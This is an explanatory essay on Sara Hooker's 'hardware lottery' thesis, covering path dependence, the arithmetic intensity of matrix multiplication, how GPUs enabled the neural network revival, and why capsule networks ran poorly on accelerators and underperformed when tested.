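# The hardware lottery: how available chips shape which AI research ideas succeed

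## What the essay claims, and why chips favour matrix multiplication

A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Sara Hooker introduced the term in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) while she worked at Google Brain, an AI research group. Her essay is part history and part position paper. Most of it concerns artificial intelligence, and her main example is the neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers. On her account, chips suitable for neural networks took decades to arrive.

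### The argument and its remedies

Hooker begins with the economics of general-purpose chips. For about half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a trend called Moore's law, and ordinary processors (CPUs) became faster as a result. A company that designed a chip for one task risked seeing the next generation of CPUs overtake it, so chipmakers concentrated on processors that could run anything. Developing a next-generation chip also cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, by Hooker's 2020 figures. AI researchers with new algorithms could not change any of this, and Hooker considers it rational that they came to treat hardware as fixed. Hardware, software and algorithms grew into separate fields.

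An algorithm depends on several things, including suitable hardware, and can fail if any one of them is missing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not make the components precisely enough. Others rediscovered its main principles a century later, when electronics made such a machine practical.

Hooker counts programming languages as part of the lottery too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to master LISP or Prolog, two languages that handle logical expressions well. These languages suited symbolic AI, in which a programmer writes down knowledge and rules and the computer reasons from them, but they were a poor fit for neural networks. Most neural network researchers had to write in lower-level languages such as C++ until better tools appeared, among them Matlab in 1992 and Torch in 2002. Hooker concludes that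 one cannot easily separate the long popularity of symbolic AI from how well it fitted the languages and machines of the time. Belief in symbolic AI may also have influenced the choice of languages, since researchers who already held it had good reason to choose a language for logic.

By 2020 general-purpose processors (CPUs) were no longer improving at the old rate, and companies were turning to accelerators, chips specialised for one class of computation. The most important for AI are the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Hooker argues that accelerators make the dominant methods cheaper and put every unusual idea at a greater disadvantage. A new chip makes commercial sense only if it will be used for more than about three years, so designers aim at methods that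 already have paying customers. Her example is two techniques for shrinking neural networks, one that removes individual connections and one that stores different numbers at different precision. Both worked well, but the chips of 2020 could not exploit either. Hooker expected later chips to catch up, because the industry agreed that it wanted smaller networks. Ideas outside the mainstream have no such customers. She cites capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on accelerators.

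She also concedes that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on hardware that nobody built, which is the main difficulty with her argument.

Hooker's remedies aim to make it easier to try new combinations of chip, software and algorithm. Machine learning may help engineers lay out new chips. Engineers can also rewire some chips after manufacture, although she admits that programming even simple algorithms on these remains painful. She asks for software that lets a researcher write an algorithm once and run it on many kinds of chip, and for better tools to measure how an algorithm uses its hardware. She also wants sustained public funding for hardware that has no immediate market, since chips made from new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. The US defence research agency DARPA had by then committed $1.5 billion to microelectronics, and China had announced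 a $47 billion semiconductor fund. Hooker thought even these sums might fall well short.

Three years later, Hooker helped to measure how portable machine-learning software was. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote, took a little over 60 functions from each of three popular libraries and ran the libraries' own tests on a GPU and a TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the sampled PyTorch functions failed partly or completely. On the GPU, 22% of the TensorFlow functions did. Of the PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips, 81.4% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. The most heavily used functions did no better than obscure ones. In JAX, the third library, only about 3% of functions failed on the TPU and 2% on the GPU, which suggests that software can be portable between these two kinds of chip when a library's developers design for it. The samples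 are small, and although the failures show how hard it can be for a researcher to switch chips, they don't show that any particular idea was abandoned because of that difficulty.

### Path dependence

Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on early events, because each adoption of an option makes the next more attractive. W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody has a preference at first. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, every other driver has a reason to join it. The winning side need not be the better one, and a modest incentive will not persuade individual drivers to switch. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded more generally that chance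 events can lock an economy into a technology that is "not necessarily efficient".

Arthur also showed how sensible individual choices can add up to a poor result, using a numerical example reproduced in *Path dependence* by the economic historian Douglas Puffert. Technique A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions. Technique B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. After 90 adoptions, B's payoff would be 31 and A's would be 19. But each newcomer compares the current payoffs, sees that A's is higher and chooses A, so B is never adopted often enough to become the better choice.

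In AI, chips and research methods reinforce each other. The main operation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers by multiplying and adding their rows and columns. Available chips do this fast, so researchers build their methods out of it. Successful methods attract paying users, and chipmakers design the next generation of chips for those users, which makes matrix multiplication even faster for the next researcher. For instance, NVIDIA added circuits dedicated to multiplying small blocks of matrices to its Volta generation of GPUs. In its June 2026 datasheet for Rubin, its newest GPU, NVIDIA advertises a "Transformer Engine", a component named after the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models.

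Researchers disagree about how often such a loop ends with the wrong winner. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Puffert summarises, argued in 1995 that people who can foresee B's higher payoff have good reason to act on it. B's owner, for example, could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert and other defenders of the theory replied that people lack this foresight when a technique is new and unproven. Both points apply to AI. A laboratory or chipmaker that recognised a superior idea would have a strong financial motive to write the software for it, or even to build the chip. But that motive has little effect if the only way to find out whether the idea is superior is to build the chip first.

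### Arithmetic intensity

Matrix multiplication suits modern chips because it does many calculations with each number the chip fetches. A chip must move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units before it can use them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations done for each byte moved to or from memory. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares an operation's arithmetic intensity with the number of calculations the chip can do per second divided by the number of bytes it can move per second. The arithmetic units limit the operation's speed if its intensity is higher than this ratio, but spend part of their time waiting for data if it is lower.

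Take two square matrices with n rows and n columns, in which each number occupies 2 bytes. Every entry of their product requires n multiplications and about n additions, and there are n² entries, so the whole multiplication takes about 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one. That makes 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3,

which grows with the size of the matrices. For n = 4,096 it is about 1,365 operations per byte. Adding the same two matrices moves the same 6n² bytes but takes only one operation per entry, so its intensity is n² ÷ 6n², or about 0.17, whatever the size.

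A current accelerator falls between these two values. NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 4 petaflops, or 4,000 trillion operations a second, for 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, and gives its memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes a second. The chip therefore has to do about 208 operations for each byte moved to stay fully busy. The June datasheet gave a preliminary bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, which would have made the threshold about 182. Rahim Amir (2026) reported the reduction at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

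The table applies these peak rates to the example.

| n = 4,096, 2-byte numbers | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | about 137 billion | about 17 million |
| Bytes moved | about 101 million | about 101 million |
| Operations per byte | about 1,365 | about 0.17 |
| Time for the arithmetic | about 34 microseconds | under 1 microsecond |
| Time to move the data | about 5 microseconds | about 5 microseconds |

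If the chip calculates and moves data at the same time, each operation takes as long as the slower of the two. The multiplication involves about 8,000 times as many arithmetic operations as the addition but takes less than seven times as long. During the addition, the chip works at under 0.1% of its peak rate. The special matrix circuits do not help with the addition, because a GPU adds matrices element by element on its ordinary cores.

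The threshold has also risen over time. NVIDIA's figures for two older GPUs imply thresholds of about 139 operations per byte for the V100 and 153 for the A100. An algorithm made up mostly of low-intensity steps runs faster when memory is faster, but it uses a smaller share of each new chip's arithmetic capacity.

Matrix multiplication can still use a chip poorly. In an NVIDIA example, a neural network layer performs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 inputs together, but only about 1 when it processes a single input, because the chip must fetch the whole table of learned numbers and uses each of them once. The chip also needs many calculations that can run side by side. A single chain of 16,000 operations on 16 bytes of data performs 1,000 operations per byte, yet it would leave nearly all of a GPU idle. An algorithm whose steps must wait for one another can therefore use a GPU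 poorly however much arithmetic it contains. Operations per byte is also only a first approximation, since real programs often read the same data more than once.

### Do the algorithms follow the hardware?

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, have shaped both AI hardware and algorithms. They describe the loop between the two in similar terms in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel. "It feels like the algorithms are following the hardware," Shazeer said. He explained that arithmetic now uses very few resources compared with moving data, and that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off roughly for that reason. It can be built from matrix multiplications, in which the arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix size and the data only with the square. Dean put more weight on Google's decision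 to build TPUs, which he described as machines for linear algebra at reduced precision. He said that earlier CPUs and GPUs had not suited deep learning especially well, and that once a machine like the TPU exists, people want to exploit it.

Patel asked Dean and Shazeer what AI would look like if the cost of memory had fallen further than the cost of arithmetic. Dean expected "a lot more lookups into very large memories". Shazeer was not sure, but suggested that it might look more like the AI of 20 years earlier. Dean had worked on a system of that kind in 2007, when he helped Google's translation team store counts of five-word sequences in the memory of 200 machines. The counts were drawn from about two trillion words of text, and the program translated by looking them up.

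The exchange bears on how much luck the lottery involves. In Arthur's example, only chance favours one side of the road. Moving data, however, takes a lot of time and energy on every manufacturer's chips, which would probably have favoured ideas heavy in arithmetic even if NVIDIA or Google had made other decisions. Those decisions still affected how strong the preference became. Shazeer recalled the reasoning as one of opportunity cost, because designers had been putting very few arithmetic units on a large area of chip that they could fill if the algorithms changed to match.

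### Timing and merit

Showing that hardware made the wrong idea win requires some measure of which idea was better. AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) extended Hooker's idea to benchmarks in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They ranked about 55 models by their scores on every possible selection of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Across the 70 selections, six different models came first. Many of the models were variants of one design, so changes in their order are less surprising than a reversal between two really different ideas would be. The paper also describes a loop much like Arthur's, in which a method that wins early recognition attracts more tuning and follow-up work, which improves its results.

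Hooker's essay supports two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the availability of suitable hardware determines when a good idea succeeds. Babbage's computer fits this claim well, because the idea was sound but the parts it needed were not available for a century. The second is that hardware lets a worse idea beat a better one. This is stronger than Hooker's definition requires, since an idea that wins because it suits the chips may also be the best one available. Evidence of delay does not establish the second claim, because if a neglected idea succeeds once the right chip appears, the better idea has still won.

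Three questions help to decide which claim a particular case supports.

- Did the idea work once hardware suited it? If it did, hardware may well have been what held it back. An idea that had suitable hardware and still failed must have had some other problem.
- Does the winner still win at equal arithmetic? Researchers can give two rivals the same number of calculations, instead of the same number of hours on the same chip. A winner that leads only by the clock owes its lead to the hardware. One that also leads at equal arithmetic has an advantage that the chip's speed cannot explain.
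- What else could explain the result? Larger collections of data, better training methods and more money often arrived in the same years as better chips, and any of them could have made the difference.

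## Neural networks before and after graphics chips

Researchers had most of the methods they needed for neural networks by 1989, but the approach was not widely accepted until the early 2010s. Hooker attributes most of the delay to unsuitable hardware.

### What researchers had in 1989

A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the network by backpropagation, a program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight affected the error, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. According to Hooker, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights to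 every part of an image, so it can find an edge or a corner anywhere without learning separate weights for each position. Fukushima and Miyake had described a deep convolutional network by 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one by backpropagation in 1989.

CPUs of the time trained neural networks slowly. Backpropagation needs millions of multiplications, most of which could run side by side, but CPUs carried out instructions one after another and fetched data from memory through a single channel, an arrangement known as the von Neumann bottleneck. CPUs could still train networks with several layers, so Hooker's statement that this "simply wasn't possible" is too strong. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reports that a convolutional network set a record of 0.40% errors on handwritten digits in 2003, and the earliest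 GPU versions it mentions date from 2005.

Large networks that did not reuse their weights in this way were much harder to train. Even in 2010, Cireşan and colleagues considered training them "next to impossible" on CPUs. Their 60,000 training images took up almost 50 megabytes, too much for a processor's fast built-in memory. Instructions that handle several numbers at once could make training at most four times faster, and computers in a cluster would spend too much time communicating.

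### Machines built for neural networks

Some engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker lists several, including the Connection Machine of 1985 and the Ring Array Processor of 1989, and says their designers favoured logic programming in Prolog and LISP.

A team at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley built the Ring Array Processor for artificial neural networks (ANNs). Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues, in *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*, say the team built it "with ANN algorithms in mind". Morgan, Beck and colleagues (1992) described it in the subtitle of *The Ring Array Processor (RAP)* as a peripheral "for connectionist applications", using an older word for neural network methods. The team also wrote a software library for neural network experiments that ran on both the machine and ordinary Unix workstations.

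Hooker's explanation of why such machines died out doesn't depend on this mistake. Each new version required custom chips, research groups shared little software, and no consumer market existed to spread the cost. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA ran out.

The correction matters to the hardware lottery argument because it means the Ring Array Processor suited neural networks rather than logic programming. A few researchers therefore had a suitable machine for neural networks in the early 1990s, yet the field as a whole did not change course. The machine's makers rated it at between 100 million and 1 billion arithmetic operations a second. A consumer graphics card of 2012 could manage about 1 trillion, at least 1,000 times as many. The Ring Array Processor was probably far too slow to show what neural networks could do.

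### The turn to graphics chips

A GPU draws a picture by doing similar calculations for many pixels at once, and the same circuits can do similar calculations for many units of a neural network. Jeff Dean's 2021 essay *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* describes the first attempts to use GPUs for this. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly 20 times faster on a GPU. But programmers had to express every calculation as a graphics operation until 2007, when NVIDIA released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs that made the work much easier.

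Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared a GTX 280 graphics card with the two-core CPU in the same computer. They trained parts of deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. The graphics card was 12.9 times faster for the smallest network and 72.6 times faster for the largest, which had 45 million weights. Training the largest on a million examples took 29 minutes on the card instead of nearly 35 hours on the CPU. Most networks of this kind in earlier papers had under 4 million weights.

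The gain depended heavily on the form of the calculation. When each group of units was connected only to its own patch of the image, the program had to multiply many small matrices instead of a few large ones, and the speedup fell to about tenfold. Copying data to and from the card could cancel the benefit. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was calculation and the rest was copying. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card during training. For sparse coding, another learning method, they designed a new algorithm that could use the GPU's parallel circuits, and achieved a speedup of 5 to 15 times.

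Many researchers still doubted that backpropagation could train deep networks, because the correction signal tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues asked whether such networks only needed more training. Their best one had 12 million weights in fully connected layers, without convolution, and learned by a method that was decades old. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, which beat the previous record of 0.39%. Training took 114.5 hours on a GPU that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than a CPU, which would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

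The same group then moved to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported speedups of 10 to 60 times and the best published results on two benchmarks of object images. For one large network, a single pass through the training data took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. They trained that network 100 times from different random starting weights to see how much the results varied. At about five passes per run, the 100 runs would have taken two years on the CPU. Faster chips let researchers do many more training runs as well as train larger networks.

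Later in 2011, a group of convolutional networks running on GPUs won a traffic sign recognition contest, making fewer errors than people did. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on both of the group's papers, describes the win in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) and says these GPU networks were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense".

The result that changed the most minds came from a 2012 contest built on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each program had to sort images into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as an error if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million weights on two GTX 580 graphics cards for five to six days. Their winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and had an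 error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Two of the seven were first trained on the full ImageNet collection, which is much larger than the contest's training set, so the other rows of the table give a fairer comparison.

| System | Top-five error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, averaging several classifiers | 26.2% |
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks, averaged, two with extra training data | 15.3% |

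Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPUs had "luckily" become powerful enough to train convolutional networks of an interesting size. The GPUs also affected the network's design. One GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network between two and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

### 16,000 cores and 12 GPUs

*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a very large network that Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained for three days on 1,000 computers with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. The network learned from unlabelled images, and some of its units came to respond to particular objects, including faces and cats. Hooker contrasts this network, which she dates to 2012, with one that solved the same task a year later using "two CPU cores and four GPUs".

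Hooker's numbers are too low. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) used three servers, each with four GPUs and two quad-core processors, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. Hooker's figure of four GPUs matches a single server. With all three servers, they trained a network of about 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days. Its best unit could tell faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing.

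Even with the corrected figure, each GPU replaced more than 1,300 CPU cores, far more than expected from measurements on single computers. The GPUs were newer, but much of the difference probably came from communication between machines. Coates and colleagues linked their servers with a high-speed network because sending a full set of weights over ordinary Ethernet could take eight seconds, while the GPU needed milliseconds to process an image.

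They also changed the neural network to suit the chip. In the original design, every unit had its own small window on the image, and their first GPU program for it ran at less than a third of the card's peak speed. They then arranged the units in blocks that shared a window, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to 65% to 82% of the card's speed on plain matrix multiplication. The change was small, and the network still learned to detect faces.

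### How much computation, and what kind

The Google network also shows that neural networks could work on ordinary processors if a laboratory had enough of them. It is therefore unclear how much of the delay came from the type of chip and how much from a general shortage of computing power.

Dean ran into the shortage early, when he trained neural networks on a 32-processor machine for his undergraduate thesis in 1990, he told Patel. He tried giving every processor a copy of the network and its own share of the examples, and he also tried giving each processor a part of the network and passing the examples from one to the next. Krizhevsky and Coates later divided their networks among GPUs in much the same way as the second method. Dean expected 32 processors to be enough to train "really awesome neural nets", but he now estimates that the field needed about a million times more computation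 than the computers of 1990 could offer. He credits Moore's law with supplying it from about 2008.

Cireşan and colleagues put the growth in computing power per euro at a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, or 10,000 to 1 million over the two decades to 2010. At the higher rate, ordinary progress would have supplied all the computing power Dean thought necessary. At the lower rate, a 40-fold speedup from GPUs would have brought the total increase to a factor of 400,000, still somewhat short of Dean's estimate. At these rates, CPUs would have taken about five to nine years to match a GPU speedup of 40 to 70 times.

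This calculation is rough. The growth figure may already include some gains from GPUs, and CPU speeds were rising more slowly by 2009, so the wait could have been longer. Dean's million is an estimate made in hindsight. Even so, on these figures GPUs seem to have brought the revival forward by years rather than the three decades that Hooker describes. For most of those decades, no affordable machine of any design was fast enough.

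### Labelled data and better methods

As chips improved, collections of labelled data also grew. In a new prologue to the ImageNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) write that the networks of the 1980s needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Until shortly before 2012, collections of labelled images typically held tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet had over 15 million, which its makers gathered from the web and paid online workers to label, and the contest used about 1.2 million of them for training. Researchers' opinions of neural networks mattered too. In about 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

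The data alone cannot explain the 2012 result. The runner-up could train on the same contest images, yet five networks with averaged predictions made far fewer errors without any extra data. Not every success depended on a collection that large. The 2010 record used only 60,000 digits, although the program stretched, rotated and distorted them again before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Photographs vary much more than digits, and the ImageNet network, with 60 million weights, tended to memorise its training images even though it had 1.2 million of them.

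Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced this problem with dropout, then a recent technique, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. They also replaced the traditional tanh unit, whose output levels off for large inputs, with the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged. A small test network learned six times faster with the new units, a considerable gain even compared with the 10- to 60-fold speedups from GPUs. They say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the traditional units.

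Better starting weights, another common explanation, seem to have mattered less in these papers. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew theirs from a bell curve. Cireşan and colleagues set their 2010 digit-recognition record with uniformly distributed random weights and the old tanh units. The older methods were enough for digits once computers were fast enough. The ImageNet result also needed several newer techniques, and nobody has measured how well each would have worked alone.

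The case supports the claim about timing well, but gives much weaker support to the claim that hardware lets a worse idea win. Before GPUs, more complex methods usually beat plain neural networks at reading digits, so a researcher who preferred those methods in 2000 was choosing what worked best on the computers available. Neural networks eventually won, but the ImageNet contest ranked entries by their errors without accounting for how much arithmetic they used, so its results don't show which approach made better use of computation.

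### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, known for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, gave a different account of AI's history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a year before Hooker's essay. He argues that researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. As computation gets cheaper, he says, the two general methods that can use more of it, search and learning, overtake these programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where networks that learn their own features replaced features designed by hand.

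If Sutton is right, neural networks were bound to win once computation became cheap enough, and it hardly matters which chip supplied it. Dean's account and the network that Google trained on CPUs both fit this view well. In the digit results, too, enough computation made up for missing structure. The plain network of 2010 had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, yet its error rate of 0.35% was the same as that of the convolutional network of 2011.

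But new chips do not speed up every method equally. On the same graphics card, Raina and colleagues gained a factor of 72.6 with one network and about 10 with another. A general method could therefore fall behind because its calculations suit the chip badly. Sutton's examples are all methods that eventually won, so they cannot show how often this happens. More computation did not always improve results either. When Coates and colleagues increased their network from 1.8 billion to 11.2 billion weights, the score of its best face detector fell slightly, from 88.2% to 86.5%. Sutton's lesson also concerns the long run. He writes that massively more computation becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project, but Dean waited nearly 20 years.

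The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears, and that making a network learn this for itself would take far more computation. He thought human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing training data. The digit experiments partly support him, since the plain network matched the convolutional one only with the help of images that people had distorted to imitate variations in handwriting. Brooks also warned that chipmakers were beginning to build particular network structures into hardware, so that new problems would require new chips. Hooker made a similar argument the following year.

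### Principles and physics

Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and large-scale machine learning, answered Hooker in 2023. He argues that successful methods adapt general principles of intelligence, which brains and machines share, to the available hardware, rather than being arbitrary products of it. The hardware isn't arbitrary either, because physics limits what anyone can build. A GPU can do a huge number of identical calculations at once but has trouble moving data fast enough. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, so it relies on sparse connections and slow signals. On this view, brains and GPUs look different mainly because they carry out similar learning under different constraints. Millidge says he states the argument more strongly than he believes it.

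The evidence supports part of Millidge's argument. Coates and colleagues kept the idea of Google's network but rearranged its units to suit a GPU, which is the sort of adaptation Millidge has in mind. The makers of the Ring Array Processor had also decided by about 1990 that neural networks needed parallel hardware, long before anyone trained one on a graphics card. That makes it harder to call the match between neural networks and GPUs a fluke, as Hooker does.

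The builders of neural network machines had a suitable design but too few customers to keep improving it. People who bought graphics cards for video games paid for the development of parallel chips instead, and neural network researchers benefited. If games had not needed fast graphics, a parallel chip would still have made sense for neural networks, but it would probably have come later and cost more.

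Millidge also concedes to Hooker that a method needs hardware close enough to it to run efficiently. He thinks that more brain-like chips, which keep memory and calculation in the same place, could support a separate line of AI methods that researchers have explored much less. We cannot tell from the history of neural networks whether those methods would do better, because neural networks eventually got a chip that suited them.

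## Capsule networks and the cost of unusual operations

Hooker uses capsule networks, a design for recognising images, as her main evidence that specialised chips now hold back unusual ideas. Neural networks eventually got chips that suited them, but capsule networks did not. Researchers have since tested whether capsules work well when speed doesn't matter, so the example can help show whether the idea was good as well as whether it came at the wrong time for the available chips.

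### What a capsule does

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton designed capsules to fix two weaknesses of convolutional networks that they described in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A convolutional network can recognise an object anywhere in an image, but it has no built-in way to handle rotation, stretching or a new viewpoint. It needs either extra detectors for each combination of these changes or many more training images, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways the object can vary. Many convolutional networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position, making it harder to tell whether an object's parts are arranged correctly.

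An ordinary unit outputs one number. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that a certain object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and slant. To keep the length below 1, the network applies a "squashing" function to the capsule's total input s:

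v = (|s|² ÷ (1 + |s|²)) × (s ÷ |s|).

An input of length 10 comes out with length 0.99, and one of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01. The direction stays the same.

Routing by agreement determines which parts belong to which whole. For example, if a capsule for a loop and a capsule for a curved stroke both predict an upright 6 in the same place, that is good evidence that a 6 is there.

1. It multiplies each lower capsule's vector by a learned matrix for each possible parent in the layer above. The result is a prediction of the parent's vector.
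2. It divides each lower capsule's output equally among the parents.
3. For each parent, it adds up the predictions, weighted by these shares, and squashes the total.
4. It compares every prediction with the parent's vector by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is large if the two arrows point the same way, and the program then increases that parent's share.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds.

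The matrices in a capsule network describe how a part relates to a whole, and this relation stays the same when the viewpoint changes. The network should therefore need fewer examples of each object.

### Capsules on accelerators

Routing involves little arithmetic for the amount of data the chip moves. In the network that Sabour and colleagues built for handwritten digits, each of 1,152 lower capsules makes a 16-number prediction for each of 10 digit capsules, for a total of 184,320 numbers per image. If each number takes up 2 bytes and the chip fetches the predictions from memory at every step, each round of routing reads them twice and does about two operations per number each time. Its arithmetic intensity is therefore about 1 operation per byte, while NVIDIA's Rubin GPU needs about 208 to stay busy. Calculating the predictions reaches at most about 8 because the matrices are so small.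 Ordinary convolutions account for nearly all of the network's arithmetic. Calculating the predictions and routing them account for only a little over 1%, but these two steps can take a much larger share of the time.

A custom kernel could avoid much of this traffic by keeping the predictions in the chip's fast internal memory. Paul Barham and Michael Isard found such kernels hard to get while working on capsules at Google, and described the problem in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). Their convolutional capsules, which apply the same small matrices all over the image, ran reasonably well on CPUs. On GPUs and TPUs, however, machine-learning software relied on a small set of kernels that experts had tuned by hand, and none of them suited these capsules.

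Barham and Isard tried compilers that generate new kernels. These could handle only small pieces of code, and the results were often slow. After an hour's search, one compiled kernel was about 8 times slower than it should have been, even for an ordinary two-dimensional convolution. The best workaround was to build the capsule layer out of operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported, but this meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

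In one of their tests, however, a compiler called Tensor Comprehensions searched for about 17 minutes and found a kernel that ran faster than hand-tuned code. The GPU could evidently run that operation fast, so at least part of the problem was software. But a full network needs many kernels, and a researcher who keeps changing the design has to repeat the search each time. Kernels also require data in one of a few fixed arrangements, so the program may have to rearrange data before and after running a new kernel.

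A course project at Princeton better shows what a small team could do. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, started from the most popular PyTorch version of the digit network and made training 2.2 times faster and classification 3.8 times faster. Some of their changes needed no new kernels. For instance, they replaced the eight separate convolutions that produced the lower capsules with a single larger one. They also merged squashing with a step that rearranged the data. The Tensor Comprehensions compiler hung on the capsule convolution, and they had to write the backpropagation calculations by hand. Two of the popular versions they examined contained mistakes, so people working with this unfamiliar design had to deal with faulty code as well as slow code.

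*CapsAcc* (2018) describes an accelerator designed for capsule networks and argues that existing chips for convolutional networks multiplied matrices efficiently but were slow at squashing and routing. Most researchers could not run their experiments on the accelerator, though, because it was only a design.

### Capsules with speed set aside

The first results were promising. Sabour and colleagues reported that a capsule network had an error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many weights. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2% and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. Capsules did less well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Averaging the predictions of seven capsule networks gave an error rate of 10.6%, about what ordinary convolutional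 networks achieved when researchers first applied them to CIFAR-10. Sabour and colleagues thought capsules would probably need "a lot more small insights" to beat convolutional networks, which were already highly developed.

Their comparison with convolutional networks turned out to overstate the advantage of capsules. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) repeated a test in which networks train on upright digits and then read rotated, stretched or slanted ones. The convolutional network in the original test lacked global average pooling, a common step that averages each feature over the whole image. They built a simple network that included it, and stopped training when the networks were about equally accurate on undistorted digits.

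| Network | Weights | Accuracy on distorted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional network | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5 million | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

The simple network easily outperformed the capsule network despite having fewer than half as many weights, and removing the routing made the capsules slightly more accurate. Gu and colleagues found some parts of the design useful, including the squashing function, but these can be added to other networks.

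Routing did no better in a wider test. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (2019), Paik, Kwak and Kim compared five published routing methods with fixed, equal links and with random ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.4% with three rounds of the original routing method, 90.9% with equal links and 91.1% with random links. Only one of the five methods beat both alternatives, by less than 0.2 percentage points. Every method did worse with ten rounds than with three. Paik and colleagues put the capsules on top of a strong 34-layer convolutional network, which may have left little for the capsules to add, but routing did not help with rotated or shifted digits either.

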